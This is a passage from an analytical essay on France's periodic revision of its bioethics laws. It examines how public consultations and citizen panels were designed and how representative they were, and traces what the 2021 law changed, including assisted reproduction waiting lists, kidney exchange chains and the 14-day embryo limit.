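The case of medical data suggests a larger effect. One of the three laws of 1994 regulated researchers' use of patients' records, but Parliament attached the review clause only to the law that amended the public health code. Thouvenin argues that the data rules soon dropped out of the debate. She predicted in 2019 that lawmakers would again overlook the pooling of millions of health records, because reviews had only ever covered the other law. Parliament did amend the data rules over the years, largely to follow European law, but it was not required to ask by a fixed date whether patients still accepted what researchers did with their records. The 2021 law did touch on artificial intelligence in medicine, in a form that OPECST now describes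 as rudimentary.

The clause therefore seems to have affected what Parliament examined, and how well it prepared, more than how often it acted. The Agence de la biomédecine, the Conseil d'État, the CCNE and OPECST all published their work between January and October 2018, and they are unlikely to have done so in the same year without a scheduled date. The big disputes would probably have reached Parliament anyway. Stem cells made it hard to keep the 1994 embryo rules unchanged, and the 2013 law shows that a new majority can act without waiting for a scheduled revision. The date probably matters more for modest changes, such as kidney exchanges between pairs of incompatible donors and patients, which Parliament allowed in 2011. A minister is unlikely to introduce a separate bill for a change of that size, although the organ donation amendment of 2016 shows that other bills can sometimes include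 one.

A scheduled revision date also gives politicians a respectable reason to postpone a question. A government that would rather not discuss embryo storage in 2026 can say that the revision is coming in 2028, and if the past is a guide, the new law will come even later.

Canada began a similar review late, while Australia completed one on time. Canada's 2016 law on medical assistance in dying required a parliamentary review to begin in June 2020. The pandemic delayed the committee's start until 2021, an election ended its work that year, and a new committee delivered the final report in February 2023. Elections and the pandemic also slowed the French revisions. In Australia, laws passed in December 2002 on cloning and embryo research required an independent review within three years. A committee chaired by a retired judge, John Lockhart, reported on time in December 2005, and Parliament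 relaxed the rules a year later through a senator's bill. Two cases are too few to show how often legislatures honour such clauses. But the Australian reviewers sat outside Parliament, so an election could not dissolve their committee, and they had a fixed reporting deadline.

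## Who takes part in the consultations, and whom do they represent?

Most participants in the États généraux have chosen to come, and many of them study medicine, work in health care or belong to an association with an interest in the next law. The organisers pick the members of the citizen panels, but these panels are small and all their members have volunteered. Parliament can therefore learn from a consultation which arguments people make, but it learns much less about how many people hold each view.

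### How the design changed

The first États généraux, in 2009, relied mainly on citizen juries. A steering committee under the deputy Jean Leonetti ran them. A polling company recruited about fifteen people for each of the three juries, in Rennes, Strasbourg and Marseille. Each jury trained over two weekends, questioned experts at a public forum and then wrote an opinion. Anyone else could submit comments through a website.

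By 2018 the CCNE was in charge, and it made the consultation much broader. Its website drew about 183,500 visitors, and about 29,000 of them posted comments or voted on proposals. About 18,500 people attended some 250 regional debates, and the CCNE held about 150 hearings. A panel of 22 citizens trained over four weekends and published three opinions alongside the CCNE's synthesis, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *États généraux de la bioéthique*.

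In 2026 the CCNE kept the debates and hearings but had no mass voting site. More than 350 people still wrote in, according to the CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse* (2026). The committee also worked with POL, a phone app that polled its users for 21 weeks (CCNE, *Dossier de presse Publication du rapport de synthèse*, 2026).

| | 2009 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Steering committee under a deputy | CCNE | CCNE |
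| Regional events | Three main public forums | About 250, with 18,500 people | About 330, with 20,000 people |
| Hearings | Juries questioned experts in public | About 150 | 118 |
| Open to anyone online | Website for comments | Website with 29,000 participants | More than 350 written contributions; polls on a phone application |
| Citizens picked by the organisers | Three juries of about 15 | Panel of 22 | Panel of 30 |

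The CCNE had hoped for more when it announced about 400 debates and 200 hearings in January 2026. The attendance figures are only roughly comparable. The 2026 total runs to the end of June, a month after the consultation closed, and the list of events begins in 2025, before the consultation opened, so part of the apparent rise since 2018 may come from a longer counting period.

### Why an open website cannot measure opinion

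People choose for themselves whether to answer on an open website, whereas a polling company decides whom to ask. Those with strong feelings, or with an association urging them on, are the most likely to take part. The problem in 2018 was that the 29,000 participants differed from other people in ways that affected their answers. They were about one French adult in 1,800, but that small share was not a problem in itself, since a good survey may question only a thousand people.

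There were clear signs that activists had mobilised. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Clap de fin d'une consultation citoyenne dominée par l'AMP* reported that anti-abortion activists had clogged some of the debates, and linked them to La Manif pour tous, which had led the protests against same-sex marriage. On the website, opponents of assisted reproduction for female couples outnumbered supporters, although polls at the time found that most French people supported it. Delfraissy, the CCNE's president, acknowledged that the site showed the views of those who had taken part.

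A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a country has a million adults, of whom 700,000 favour a reform and 300,000 oppose it. The supporters have only a casual interest, and one in a thousand of them takes part on the official website, which makes 700. Of the opponents, 10,000 belong to an association that emails them a link and suggested wording, and one in five of these members takes part, which makes 2,000. The other 290,000 opponents take part at the same rate as the supporters, which adds 290. Of the 2,990 participants, 77% oppose the reform, although 70% of the country's adults favour it.

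A bigger turnout would not help. If everyone became twice as likely to take part, the site would have 5,980 participants and opposition would still stand at 77%. Counting votes instead of people increases the distortion if committed people vote more often. If each association member who responds votes on twenty proposals and every other participant votes on five, opponents cast 92% of the votes. Giving more weight to under-represented ages or regions, as pollsters often do, would also fail, because the association's members differ from neighbours of the same age in the very opinion the organisers want to measure. A random sample of 1,000 adults would put opposition at 30%, give or take about three points, if the people selected agreed to answer.

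The association in this example has done nothing wrong, since its members are citizens and the organisers invited everybody. But it would be a mistake to read the result as a vote. An open consultation is much better at collecting arguments than at measuring public support, because a single contributor can point out a consequence that everyone else overlooked.

Delfraissy defended the 2018 consultation on similar grounds. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *États généraux de la bioéthique*, he said that the different tools compensated for one another and that the synthesis would set out arguments on each theme as well as opinions for and against. The first point is weaker than the second, because tools compensate for one another only if they have different biases, and websites, public meetings and hearings all favour people who are already organised.

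Self-selection also affects which subjects are discussed. In 2018, about a quarter of the regional debates dealt with assisted reproduction and another quarter with genomics, while neuroscience, the environment and stem cells had between one and five debates each, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bioéthique*. In 2009, stem cells had been considered important enough to have their own jury.

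### Who came in 2026

The CCNE reports that students, most of them in health subjects, made up 32% of the people at its latest regional events. Nearly 10% attended as professionals, mostly from the health sector. The general public accounted for 48%, but the CCNE suspects that these people too were better informed than most. The events usually consisted of an expert lecture followed by discussion, which assumes some familiarity with the subject. Almost all the events took place in towns, although a third of the population lives in rural communes.

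The regional forums made a particular effort to reach young people. They held 57 events for students, with 5,272 participants. More than half of them came to just 13 events on restraint in medicine. These averaged over 200 people each, which suggests they were more like lectures than group discussions. Another 693 people attended events for secondary school pupils.

The hearings were for organisations. The CCNE contacted about 180 and also accepted requests to be heard, subject to the view of the committee that monitored the États généraux. Those it heard included 47 associations, 34 learned societies, 29 institutions and a small group of religious and philosophical movements. Some were on opposite sides of the main disputes. Alliance Vita and the Fondation Lejeune, which oppose embryo research, were heard, as were the family planning movement, associations of gay and lesbian parents and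 a committee that campaigns for legal surrogacy. Each organisation sent two or three pages beforehand and spoke separately from its opponents.

Such hearings can represent organised opinion fairly. They are less suited to people who have a stake in the law but belong to no association, such as a patient who gave up on treatment because the waiting list was too long. An association sometimes speaks for these people, though it may never have asked them what they want.

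Almost half the hearings dealt with reproduction, compared with 16% of the regional events for which the forums wrote a summary. The most frequent subject at those events was restraint in medicine, at about 20%. The regional forums chose the subjects, partly according to which experts were available, so the regional figures reflect what the forums offered the public. They do not establish that ordinary people care less about reproduction than campaigners do. The forums wrote summaries for 258 of the 330 events, so the drafters of the synthesis had none for the other 72.

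The CCNE insists that the États généraux are not a poll. In the synthesis, it puts an asterisk beside some statements of agreement to remind readers that participants do not represent the population. Yet in its July press kit, it reports that "a majority of participants" accepted genetic tests for family history and that most did not seem to want legal surrogacy, and it lists "points of consensus". A deputy who reads only the press kit could easily take these for findings about the French public, despite the warning near the front. The polls on the phone application add to the confusion because their respondents chose to take part, as the website's users did in 2018.

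### The citizen panel of 2026

A panel chosen by lot is supposed to avoid self-selection, because nobody can join just by being more determined than others. The CCNE gave the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) the task of running one. How far the panel avoided self-selection depends on how the CESE recruited its members. The appendix to the CESE's *Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique* (2026) describes the recruitment in detail.

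The CESE hired a contractor that holds a large database of people who have shown an interest in citizen consultations or consumer panels. Some had joined after a phone call or an advertisement, and others had signed up on their own. The contractor emailed 2,004 people drawn at random from those who lived in metropolitan France and were of the right age. Of these, 285 (14%) replied, and 270 of those met the criteria. The contractor then telephoned people from this group at random, and as each quota filled up it called only people who fit the remaining quotas, until it had thirty participants. One woman withdrew the day before the first session, too late to be replaced.

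The lottery therefore drew on people who had already volunteered once, and they had to volunteer again by replying to the email. The CCNE acknowledges that the method excluded people who take little interest in civic life or are uncomfortable with digital tools, and that those who replied probably had more free time and felt more entitled to speak. Self-selection was less of a problem for the panel than for the website, because a campaign group could not have flooded the panel, but someone who distrusts public consultations still had almost no chance of being on it.

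The quotas produced a varied group, but not one that matched the French population. Half the members were women, and nine lived in rural areas, which the regional debates had largely missed. But half were 35 or under, about twice that age group's share of French adults. This may be because the CCNE had first planned a panel to represent the young population. Île-de-France, the region around Paris, had two members although nearly a fifth of mainland France's population lives there, while Corsica had one. The overseas territories had none, even though health there was one of the consultation's ten themes.

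Age mattered especially for one of the panel's two questions, how far doctors should go in treating patients. Retired people face that question more often than anyone else and make up more than a quarter of French adults, but only three of the panel's thirty members were retired.

### Nine days of work

The panel met for three sessions of three days between 25 February and 9 April. In the first session, members agreed on rules for their discussions, learned what ethical reasoning involves and heard introductions to the panel's two subjects. They spent the second on genetic tests and the third on what the CESE called fair care.

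The CESE's *États généraux de la bioéthique* (2026) describes a committee set up at the CCNE's request to deliberate on two questions. The members did not choose these questions, which were in the brief from the start. The first was whether French law should give people access to genetic tests without a prescription, either for medical purposes or to learn about their origins, and under what safeguards. France bans such tests, but between 100,000 and 200,000 people a year order them from foreign companies, according to the CESE's *Synthèse Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026). The second was how far to treat patients.

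The CCNE had a large part in educating the panel whose advice it would later receive, though it describes the panel as fully independent and says that the committee supplied only expertise. Régis Aubry, a former CCNE member, introduced ethical reasoning and then fair care. Sylvie Odent, a current member, was one of three speakers who introduced the topic of genetic tests, and Delfraissy closed the first session.

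There was more disagreement in the second session. Natalia Pouzyreff, a deputy who had tabled a bill to let people trace their origins through genetic tests, appeared opposite Catherine Bourgain, a geneticist and sociologist. A lawyer explained the rules on genetic data, and two officers from the gendarmerie's forensic laboratory spoke. Members then drafted proposals and, before settling on them, presented them to a new group of experts, who pointed out difficulties. The organisers called this reversal of roles an inverted hearing.

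The members did much of their work in small groups. The organisers sometimes mixed people at random and sometimes grouped those who agreed, so that each camp could develop its case before the others criticised it. The programme began with two options, legalisation and a continued ban, but the members ended up with three because they separated tests about ancestry from tests about disease. They were evidently able to reframe the question they were given, and some of them changed their minds.

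Of the 28 members counted, 20 wanted to legalise genetic tests that reveal a person's origins and keep the ban on medical ones without a prescription. The state would certify the companies. Users would pay the full price and take the test in a pharmacy or laboratory after showing identification. They would first sign a form stating which results they wanted and whether researchers or the police could use their data. The companies would have to store the data in the European Union.

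Five members preferred to ban both kinds of test. They prioritised the right not to know, since one person's test can expose a relative who never agreed to it, such as an anonymous donor or a woman who gave birth without leaving her name. Three members wanted to legalise both, beginning with ancestry tests. They argued that people already use them and that a legal market would be easier to supervise.

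On fair care, the panel said patients should have the final say on any treatment and put quality of life ahead of prolonging life by every possible means. It accepted that good care may include deciding not to treat. It also recommended that doctors practise for a time in areas that lack them, that the health system invest more in prevention, and that people who look after sick relatives have stronger legal status.

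One of the panel's best features is how it recorded disagreement. The three camps on genetic tests each wrote a statement, and the opinion includes all three, with the number of supporters and detailed proposals. Objections to individual recommendations appear in short notes below them. Some members who favoured ancestry tests, for instance, thought sixteen was too young to take one, and a few wanted companies to hand all data to the police. The opinion also leaves open some questions, including whether health insurance should pay less to patients who skip preventive check-ups, because no answer to that one won a majority.

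The members present unanimously adopted the full text, accepting it as a record of their work without necessarily agreeing with everything in it. Readers can see where the reasons diverged, which a percentage alone would have hidden. However, the notes are less exact than the main count because they mention "a minority" without giving its size.

The panel's percentages are weak evidence of public opinion. Even if the CESE had drawn its 28 voters at random, a result of 71% would have a margin of error of about 17 points in either direction. The majority is better evidence of what a mixed group may conclude after hearing both sides, although another thirty people who heard other speakers might have concluded something else.

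### Two questions out of ten

The États généraux covered ten themes, but the panel dealt with part of one and most of another because each question took a three-day session and about a day of preparation. Giving ten questions the same care would have taken some forty days. A panel that hurried through every theme would probably have produced vague statements about dignity and solidarity.

The choice of questions is harder to defend. Campaigners at the hearings were most active on reproduction, so a selected panel could have added most on that subject. Parliament will have to decide whether to allow surrogacy, whether a woman may carry a child conceived with her partner's egg, and whether clinics may use embryos after a man's death. On all three questions, it has only the views of organisations and of people who chose to attend a debate. In the 2009 consultation, by contrast, the Rennes jury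 was assigned reproduction.

One possible defence is that a panel works best on questions where people have not yet taken sides. Few members would have arrived with a firm view on ancestry tests, while some might have had one on surrogacy. But when opinions are already firm, Parliament most needs to know whether a week of evidence would change them.

Separating the subjects had another drawback. The CCNE concluded afterwards that reproduction and genomic medicine should be considered together, because so much genetic testing now concerns future children. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 93* (2026), Delfraissy told deputies that the hardest question in genetics was whether couples with no family history of disease should be able to have their genes tested before conceiving. The panel was asked about tests that anyone can order, so it had little reason to examine preconception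 testing in depth.

### Disputes over framing and neutrality

Critics have questioned who takes part in the consultations and who sets the terms of the debate. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of a hearing on the 2019 bill records a deputy asking whether the États généraux had represented the population or whether experts and activists had dominated them. In June 2026 Sandrine Dogor-Such, of the far-right Rassemblement national, asked Delfraissy what guaranteed that the debate would remain pluralist and not put social expectations above human dignity.

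Thibault Bazin, a conservative deputy, listed practices that the CCNE had treated as ethical red lines, including surrogacy, and asked why its objections seemed to soften as demand grew, when the ethical issues had not changed. Delfraissy replied that values such as dignity and fair access remained essential but were not necessarily untouchable. He said that science and society had both changed, and that the committee had to understand what citizens expected without agreeing to everything.

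His answer is reasonable for an ethics committee, but it makes the quality of the consultation more important. If the CCNE is willing to reconsider its position in light of what citizens expect, it needs to know whether it has heard citizens in general or only the most active. Bioy, from the opposite side, suspects that the 2011 majority liked the procedure because participants were cautious. Both sides suspect that whoever designs the consultation can influence its result.

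Delfraissy described the CCNE's role as "very neutral", and the evidence largely supports him on the hearings. Neutrality is harder to achieve in choosing subjects. The CCNE chose the ten themes, adding three of them (restraint in medicine, prevention and health overseas) with the regional forums' agreement. It left out the end of life, gender identity and animal experiments, among other subjects, but participants raised them anyway. Omitting the end of life was defensible because Parliament was already considering it, but participants' priorities clearly differed from the organisers'.

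There is a similar concern about the panel. It was asked whether the law should change "and under what safeguards", which invites people to start designing the safeguards. In April 2026, the month the panel finished, the CESE also issued its own opinion in favour of open access to ancestry tests at the user's expense. The panel, which the CESE hosted, reached the same conclusion. There is no evidence that the CESE influenced the panel, and the five members who wanted a full ban had space to say so. But an institution that is forming its own position on a question is not the ideal host for a panel on it.

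A team under Pierre-Henri Duée, a former CCNE member, drafted the synthesis. Delfraissy corrected the draft, and the full committee discussed it on 4 June and had some of its remarks included. The CCNE concedes that any drafter may introduce bias, and its members could comment on this summary of other people's views when they were about to give their own opinion.

OPECST is supposed to provide the outside check, but its evaluation can come late. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 50* (2019) records that OPECST examined its evaluation of the 2018 synthesis on 4 July 2019. This was a year after the consultation and in the same month as the government's bill, too late to bring anyone who had been missing into the debate.

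The CCNE now makes many of these criticisms itself, which is its most convincing reply to its critics. It says the results reflect varied contributions and do not express the general will, and it accepts a duty to consider them in its own thinking. But it has not changed the parts of the design that cause these problems, such as the reliance on lectures in towns.

### The permanent committee

After the 2018 consultation, the CCNE proposed making the citizen committee permanent. Parliament instead used the 2021 law to require public debates every year. For the next États généraux, the CESE had to recruit thirty new people and spend the first of its three sessions teaching them the basics.

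A permanent committee would have kept that knowledge. It could have followed the law between revisions and taken up subjects one at a time, which would have made it easier to cover more than two of the ten questions. It could also have told Parliament whether a bill respected the conditions that citizens had attached to their recommendations. One objection is that people who meet ethicists and officials for years gradually come to think like them, and so stop representing the public. Replacing a third of the members every year would reduce that risk, but the committee would lose some of its experience.

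Giovanna Marsico, the 2026 panel's independent guarantor, called it a significant advance that was "still under construction", with an unsettled balance between participation and power. The panel's work ended when it presented its opinion to the CCNE on 9 April 2026, more than two years before Parliament's deadline. Its members said they hoped their recommendations would inform the law, but they have no further role in the procedure.

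## What did the revisions change, and did the public's views matter?

Parliament adopted three of the most debated proposals of the 2018 consultation and rejected two others. The 2021 law opened assisted reproduction to single women and female couples, gave people conceived with donated eggs or sperm the right to learn about their origins as adults, and let women freeze their eggs without a medical reason. The CESE lists these three among the law's main advances. Surrogacy remained illegal, and predictive genetic testing tightly restricted. The consultation probably decided none of the five questions. The government had announced the most controversial reform before the first debate opened, and the CCNE had already endorsed it.

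### Five questions from consultation to law

The CCNE summarised the 2018 debates in its *Rapport de synthèse du Comité consultatif national d’éthique* and gave its advice that September in *Avis 129* (2018). The government tabled its bill the following July.

| Question | Arguments on each side | CCNE's advice, September 2018 | Government bill, July 2019 | 2021 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted reproduction for single women and female couples | Equal access to treatment; a child's interest in having a father | In favour, as in 2017 | Included | Allowed |
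| Access to the donor's identity | The right to know one's origins; the fear of losing donors | In favour, for future sperm donors | Included | Allowed from adulthood |
| Egg freezing without a medical reason | Women's freedom to choose; pressure from employers to postpone children | In favour, after reservations in 2017 | Included | Allowed, normally at non-profit centres |
| Surrogacy | Help for women who cannot carry a child; exploitation of those who carry one for others | Against | Left out | Still banned |
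| Predictive genetic testing | Avoiding serious disease; the risk of eugenics | In favour of wider access | Wider access left out | Still limited, with small extensions |

Extending assisted reproduction to female couples had been on the political agenda for years before the États généraux began in January 2018. François Hollande supported it in his 2012 presidential campaign, but his government left it out of the 2013 law on same-sex marriage. Emmanuel Macron supported it in his 2017 campaign. The CCNE endorsed it that June in its Opinion 126, and in September Marlène Schiappa, the minister for gender equality, said the government would propose it in 2018.

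Opponents then outnumbered supporters on the consultation website, but the CCNE repeated its advice. Le Quotidien du médecin's *Le CCNE dit oui à la PMA et aux diagnostics prénataux* found few surprises in it. The government put the measure in the first article of its bill. The Sénat removed it at second reading in 2021, and the Assemblée restored it. The website did not measure public opinion, but neither the committee nor the government visibly changed its position in response to anything else it heard.

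Nobody changed position on surrogacy either. Macron had opposed legalising it in France during his campaign, and the CCNE opposed it both before and after the consultation. Many participants also opposed it, so the outcome matched their views, but it would very likely have been the same without their input.

Parliament did change its mind about the right to know a donor's identity, but pressures other than the consultation may explain why. A government bill of 2010 would have let people learn who their donor was if the donor agreed, and deputies removed that measure before passing the 2011 law. Ten years later they accepted a stronger version, under which anyone who wants to donate must agree in advance to be identified. In the meantime, adults conceived with donated sperm had campaigned and gone to court, and technology had weakened the old rule. In January 2018, the month the consultation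 opened, one of these campaigners, Arthur Kermalvezen, announced that he had found his donor through a commercial DNA test. French law forbade such tests but could not stop people from ordering them abroad. Whatever participants in a consultation think, a clinic can no longer promise lifelong anonymity when a donor's cousin can reveal a family link by sending saliva to an American company.

Egg freezing is the strongest case for the public's influence because the CCNE changed its position between June 2017 and September 2018, and the consultation took place in between. In 2017 most of its members had found the practice hard to justify, since a woman has to take hormones and have eggs removed that she may never use. In 2018, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *AMP, recherche sur l’embryon et cellules souches, génétique*, the committee supported offering it, without encouraging it, to any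 woman who wanted it after medical advice. The number of members who signed a minority statement on assisted reproduction fell from ten to two.

The timing suggests that the hearings or debates persuaded some members, but the fall from ten dissenters to two may have other causes. The Académie nationale de médecine, a body of senior doctors, had come out in favour of egg freezing in 2017. Half the CCNE's members also changed every two years then, so the fall could reflect new members as much as new opinions. If the consultation did persuade the committee, the few dozen hearings with doctors and associations are a more likely cause than the thousands of votes on the website.

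### Where the government refused

Genetic testing is the clearest case in which the CCNE asked for a change and did not get it. A person can carry one faulty copy of a gene without being ill. If both partners carry a faulty copy of the same gene, each of their children has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both copies and, for many such diseases, of becoming ill. If one person in thirty carries a faulty copy of a particular gene, both partners will be carriers in about one couple in 900, and about one birth in 3,600 will be affected. Most of these couples have no sick relatives, so a doctor who tests only people with a family history will miss them.

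AP-HP's *Révision de la loi relative à la bioéthique* (2018) reports that the CCNE wanted to offer preconception testing to everyone of childbearing age who asked for it after a genetic consultation. The committee also wanted a pilot study of genetic testing in the general population for preventive medicine. In Le Quotidien du médecin's *Le Comité national d’éthique appelle à faire bouger la loi*, the immunologist Alain Fischer praised the committee for adapting ethical rules to scientific knowledge. The government left general preconception testing out of its bill, and Parliament did not add it.

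The 2021 law did make smaller changes. Doctors who find a dangerous genetic variant while looking for something else may now tell the patient, if the patient agrees. Hospitals may use genetic tests in the national newborn screening programme, and since September 2025 they have offered all parents a test of their newborn for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. These changes expanded testing within medical care but did not open it to healthy adults who are curious about their risks.

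The CCNE also wanted to let a woman use a frozen embryo after her partner's death if the couple had planned to have the child, but the law still forbids this. So its advice, like the consultation, did not bind the government. Ministers followed the advice on reforms they already wanted or were willing to accept, and ignored it on others.

No major provision of the 2021 law clearly resulted from the consultation, judged by a good test of influence: whether somebody with power changed position afterwards and gave the consultation as a reason. The best candidates are procedural changes. The CCNE said in its 2018 synthesis that it would propose ways to organise ethical debate in France, and Parliament then required public debates every year and gave associations of patients and families six seats on the committee. The public may also have influenced details and safeguards, since a ministry can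 act on a good objection from a regional debate without recording where it came from. But outsiders cannot check this, because the government did not have to explain which contributions it had accepted or rejected.

### How end-of-life care left the cycle

End-of-life care was among the main themes of the 2018 consultation. The CCNE advised against a new law, arguing that France should first apply the existing one properly and improve palliative care. The government left the subject out of its 2019 bill, and the 2021 law does not cover it.

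In September 2022 the CCNE changed its 2018 position and found that assistance in dying could ethically be allowed under strict conditions. Macron, who had promised a citizens' convention on the subject during his re-election campaign, asked the CESE to organise one. Its 184 members, chosen by lot, met over nine weekends between December 2022 and April 2023. About three quarters of those who voted wanted to allow some form of assisted dying, although they disagreed about whether patients should take the lethal substance themselves or could ask a doctor to give it. They also asked for much better palliative care.

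The government presented a bill in April 2024, but it lapsed two months later when Macron dissolved the Assemblée. Deputies revived the proposal and passed it by 305 votes to 199 in May 2025. Parliament was still considering it when the CCNE opened the États généraux in January 2026.

The convention had a clearer effect than the 2018 consultation. Its members spent 27 days on one question and voted on particular options, and the government had promised to respond. The resulting bill allowed assisted dying, as most members had recommended. But the President had chosen the subject and hinted that he supported reform, so a vote against it would have better tested his willingness to listen. Scheduled revision played almost no part. A president decided to reopen the subject, and an unscheduled election then delayed the bill, much as elections had delayed the bioethics laws.

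### What happened after 2021

In OPECST's June 2026 evaluation, Leseul and colleagues report that treatment with donated sperm rose sixfold after the reform. Officials had greatly underestimated demand from single women, who now make up almost half the people waiting for it. Female couples account for less than 40% and heterosexual couples for about 15%. The public argument before the reform had been mostly about female couples, so officials may have prepared for the group that attracted the most attention.

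Patients wait an average of a year and a half between booking an appointment and their first attempt with donated sperm, and two years for donated eggs. For egg freezing, fewer than a third of the requests made by the end of 2025 had led to treatment, and over half the requests came from the Paris region. Some of the other women were still waiting and some had presumably given up, so not all were refused. But fertility falls quickly after 35, so a woman who applies at 36 may lose much of the benefit while she waits.

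Clinics were already busy before the law changed. They need operating theatres to remove eggs, and they share these and their staff with other departments. Only about 1,000 people donate sperm and 1,000 donate eggs each year, and donors whose families come from outside Europe are especially scarce. Some patients import sperm or eggs from foreign banks, though there were only 98 such requests in 2025. More go abroad for treatment, usually to Spain, and claims for reimbursement of treatment abroad doubled between 2019 and 2025.

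Some centres reacted to the shortage by ranking patients, which let staff put single women further down the list even though Parliament had given them the same legal access as couples. Leseul and colleagues found discrimination, especially against single women, which they attribute partly to unconscious bias among professionals. Centres also differed in how they treated women over 41 or 42 and women with obesity, and some overseas centres were in an unsatisfactory state.

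The state did not need an earlier OPECST evaluation to discover these waits, because the Agence de la biomédecine already collects and publishes figures on requests and treatments. If clinics can treat 1,000 women a year and 1,500 apply, 500 are waiting at the end of the first year, and a new patient faces a delay of six months. If nothing changes, the delay reaches two years by the end of the fourth year, when OPECST's evaluation was due, but the gap would have been obvious from the first year's figures. The state needed to pay for more staff and operating theatres, recruit donors and perhaps allow more centres to take part.

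The evaluation was more useful for finding rules that made the shortage worse. One such rule largely restricted egg freezing to non-profit centres, and the government moved to loosen it within five months of OPECST's report. Parliament's evaluators have less influence over money and staff, since they can report a shortage of anaesthetists but have no power to hire them.

They also lacked the government's report on the national stock of eggs and sperm. The report was overdue, but its deadline gave Parliament no way to make the government write it. The report would have been particularly useful because the new rule on donors' identity made the stock harder to manage. From the end of March 2025, clinics could use only donations from people who had agreed to be identified, which made older donations unusable for new patients. Without national figures, Parliament could not easily tell whether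 clinics would have enough eggs and sperm.

Kidney exchanges show how a useful permission can fail for years because of a technical condition. If a man's kidney is incompatible with his wife, he may be able to give it to a stranger whose own donor is compatible with her. The 2011 law allowed two such pairs to exchange kidneys. In 2021 Parliament allowed chains of up to six pairs, according to the Assemblée nationale's minutes of OPECST's meeting. French hospitals still perform fewer than ten such transplants a year, compared with about a hundred in Britain. They organised one chain of three pairs in 2024 and one of four in May 2026.

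OPECST says one cause is the rule that surgeons must complete all the operations in a chain within 24 hours. The limit presumably protects patients from a donor who withdraws after his relative has received a kidney. But a chain of four pairs needs eight operations, and hospitals short of theatres and anaesthetists struggle to fit them into a day. Britain has no such limit. OPECST wants to abolish it and to let people donate a kidney to a stranger, which could start a chain or restart one that has broken. A periodic evaluation should find defects like this one, which matters a great deal to some patients but is too small to attract a campaign. Even so, France took fifteen years and two revisions to reach this point.

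Other parts of the law worked better. Parliament had set new conditions for treating children born with variations in the development of their genitals, some of whom had undergone surgery before they could express a view. Specialist teams must now discuss each case and tell the parents that doing nothing is an option, and doctors must seek the child's consent if the child is old enough to give it. The number of these medical and surgical procedures then fell markedly. This change did not require additional staff or donors on the scale that assisted reproduction did, and doctors could comply largely by performing fewer procedures.

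### Does repeated review only loosen the rules?

Opponents of the reforms object more fundamentally to the cycle itself. Thibault Bazin complained to Delfraissy in June 2026 that the CCNE's objections seem to weaken as demand grows, which implies that regular review makes every prohibition temporary. The record since 1994 partly supports this objection.

| Year | Looser rules | Stricter or newly written restrictions |
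|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Five-year exceptions to the ban on embryo research; more relatives may donate organs | Human reproductive cloning becomes a serious crime; cloning embryos for research is banned |
| 2011 | Kidney exchanges; adults without children may donate eggs or sperm | The ban on embryo research becomes permanent, although with exceptions |
| 2013 | Authorisation replaces the ban on embryo research | None |
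| 2021 | Assisted reproduction for all women; egg freezing; kidney chains; disclosure of incidental genetic findings; end of the special bar on blood donation by men who have sex with men | 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory; conditions on treating children with genital variations; stricter registration of children born to surrogates abroad |

Access to the donor's identity does not fit either column, because it gives donor-conceived people a right by taking away the donor's anonymity. Some entries are also debatable. The 2011 law confirmed the ban on embryo research but restored the exceptions, which had already expired. The 14-day limit followed a norm scientists worldwide already observed, so it changed little for French researchers.

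Even with these doubts, most of the important changes loosened the rules, and none of the four laws withdrew a major permission that an earlier one had granted. A plausible reason is that a failed proposal can return at the next revision, while a successful one soon has patients, clinics and children whose interests depend on it. Suppose a reform has a one-in-five chance of passing at each revision and Parliament never reverses it. The chance that it becomes law within four revisions is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Real votes are not independent, but the example shows why people who want to keep a ban may dislike scheduled revisions, which require them to defend it each time.

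Each reform also makes some remaining bans harder to justify. When only heterosexual couples could use assisted reproduction, the question of whether one woman in a couple could carry an embryo made with the other's egg didn't arise. Since 2021 a single woman has been able to conceive with a stranger's sperm, but a widow still can't use the embryo she created with her husband. Leseul and colleagues note that the 2021 reform reopened both questions. Supporters of these changes would say that Parliament is removing inconsistencies, while opponents would say that its own reforms created them.

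The 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory may be the next test. British and American advisers proposed it in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the embryo's tissues start to differentiate at about day 15 and partly because an embryo can no longer split into twins after day 14. For decades no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. Researchers now expect to be able to, and some want to study embryos up to day 28, which could help to explain miscarriages. After day 28 they can use tissue from miscarriages and abortions, so the two weeks before that are the period they cannot study. Opponents cite the embryo's moral status and doubt that an embryo in a dish would still develop normally. The scientific case for extending the limit is serious, but nothing about the embryo at day 14 has changed. The limit came under pressure only when it began to prevent something that researchers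 could do, which is close to Bazin's point.

Delfraissy replied that the values remain while science and society change. That fits donor anonymity fairly well, since DNA tests had undermined it, but it fits the CCNE's reversal on egg freezing less well, because the risks of hormone treatment and egg removal had hardly changed between June 2017 and September 2018. The committee may have thought again and reached a better answer, but then it would have to accept that its own judgement had changed, as well as society.

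The objection is weaker as a criticism of the review clause itself. The 1994 laws were strict, so most possible changes would loosen them. Spain opened assisted reproduction to single women in 1988, and Britain made access easier for single women and female couples in 2008, both without a seven-year review cycle. France itself changed its rules on embryo research in 2013, outside the schedule. Scientific competition also encourages looser rules, with or without a review. The Assemblée nationale's minutes of a 2018 hearing on the consultation record the argument that China had become a major scientific power since the 2011 law, while ethical thinking there was in its infancy.

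Several prohibitions have also survived every revision. It is still illegal to use surrogacy, pay donors, clone a person, transfer a research embryo to a womb or create embryos for research. That last ban has extra protection because France has ratified the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and medicine that contains the same prohibition. A new majority in Parliament could not escape the treaty just by amending the bioethics law.

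Reviewers do recommend new restrictions, especially on technologies that have only recently come into use. OPECST wants to keep the full ban on brain implants outside medicine and research. For children, it would ban all devices that record or alter brain activity outside those settings, including headsets sold for games and relaxation, until scientists know more about the effects on a developing brain. It also wants to stop employers from using brain data to select or assess workers. Regular review seems to loosen old prohibitions that many people want lifted and to tighten rules in new fields, where few people yet stand to lose from the restrictions.

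### What the CCNE advises for 2028

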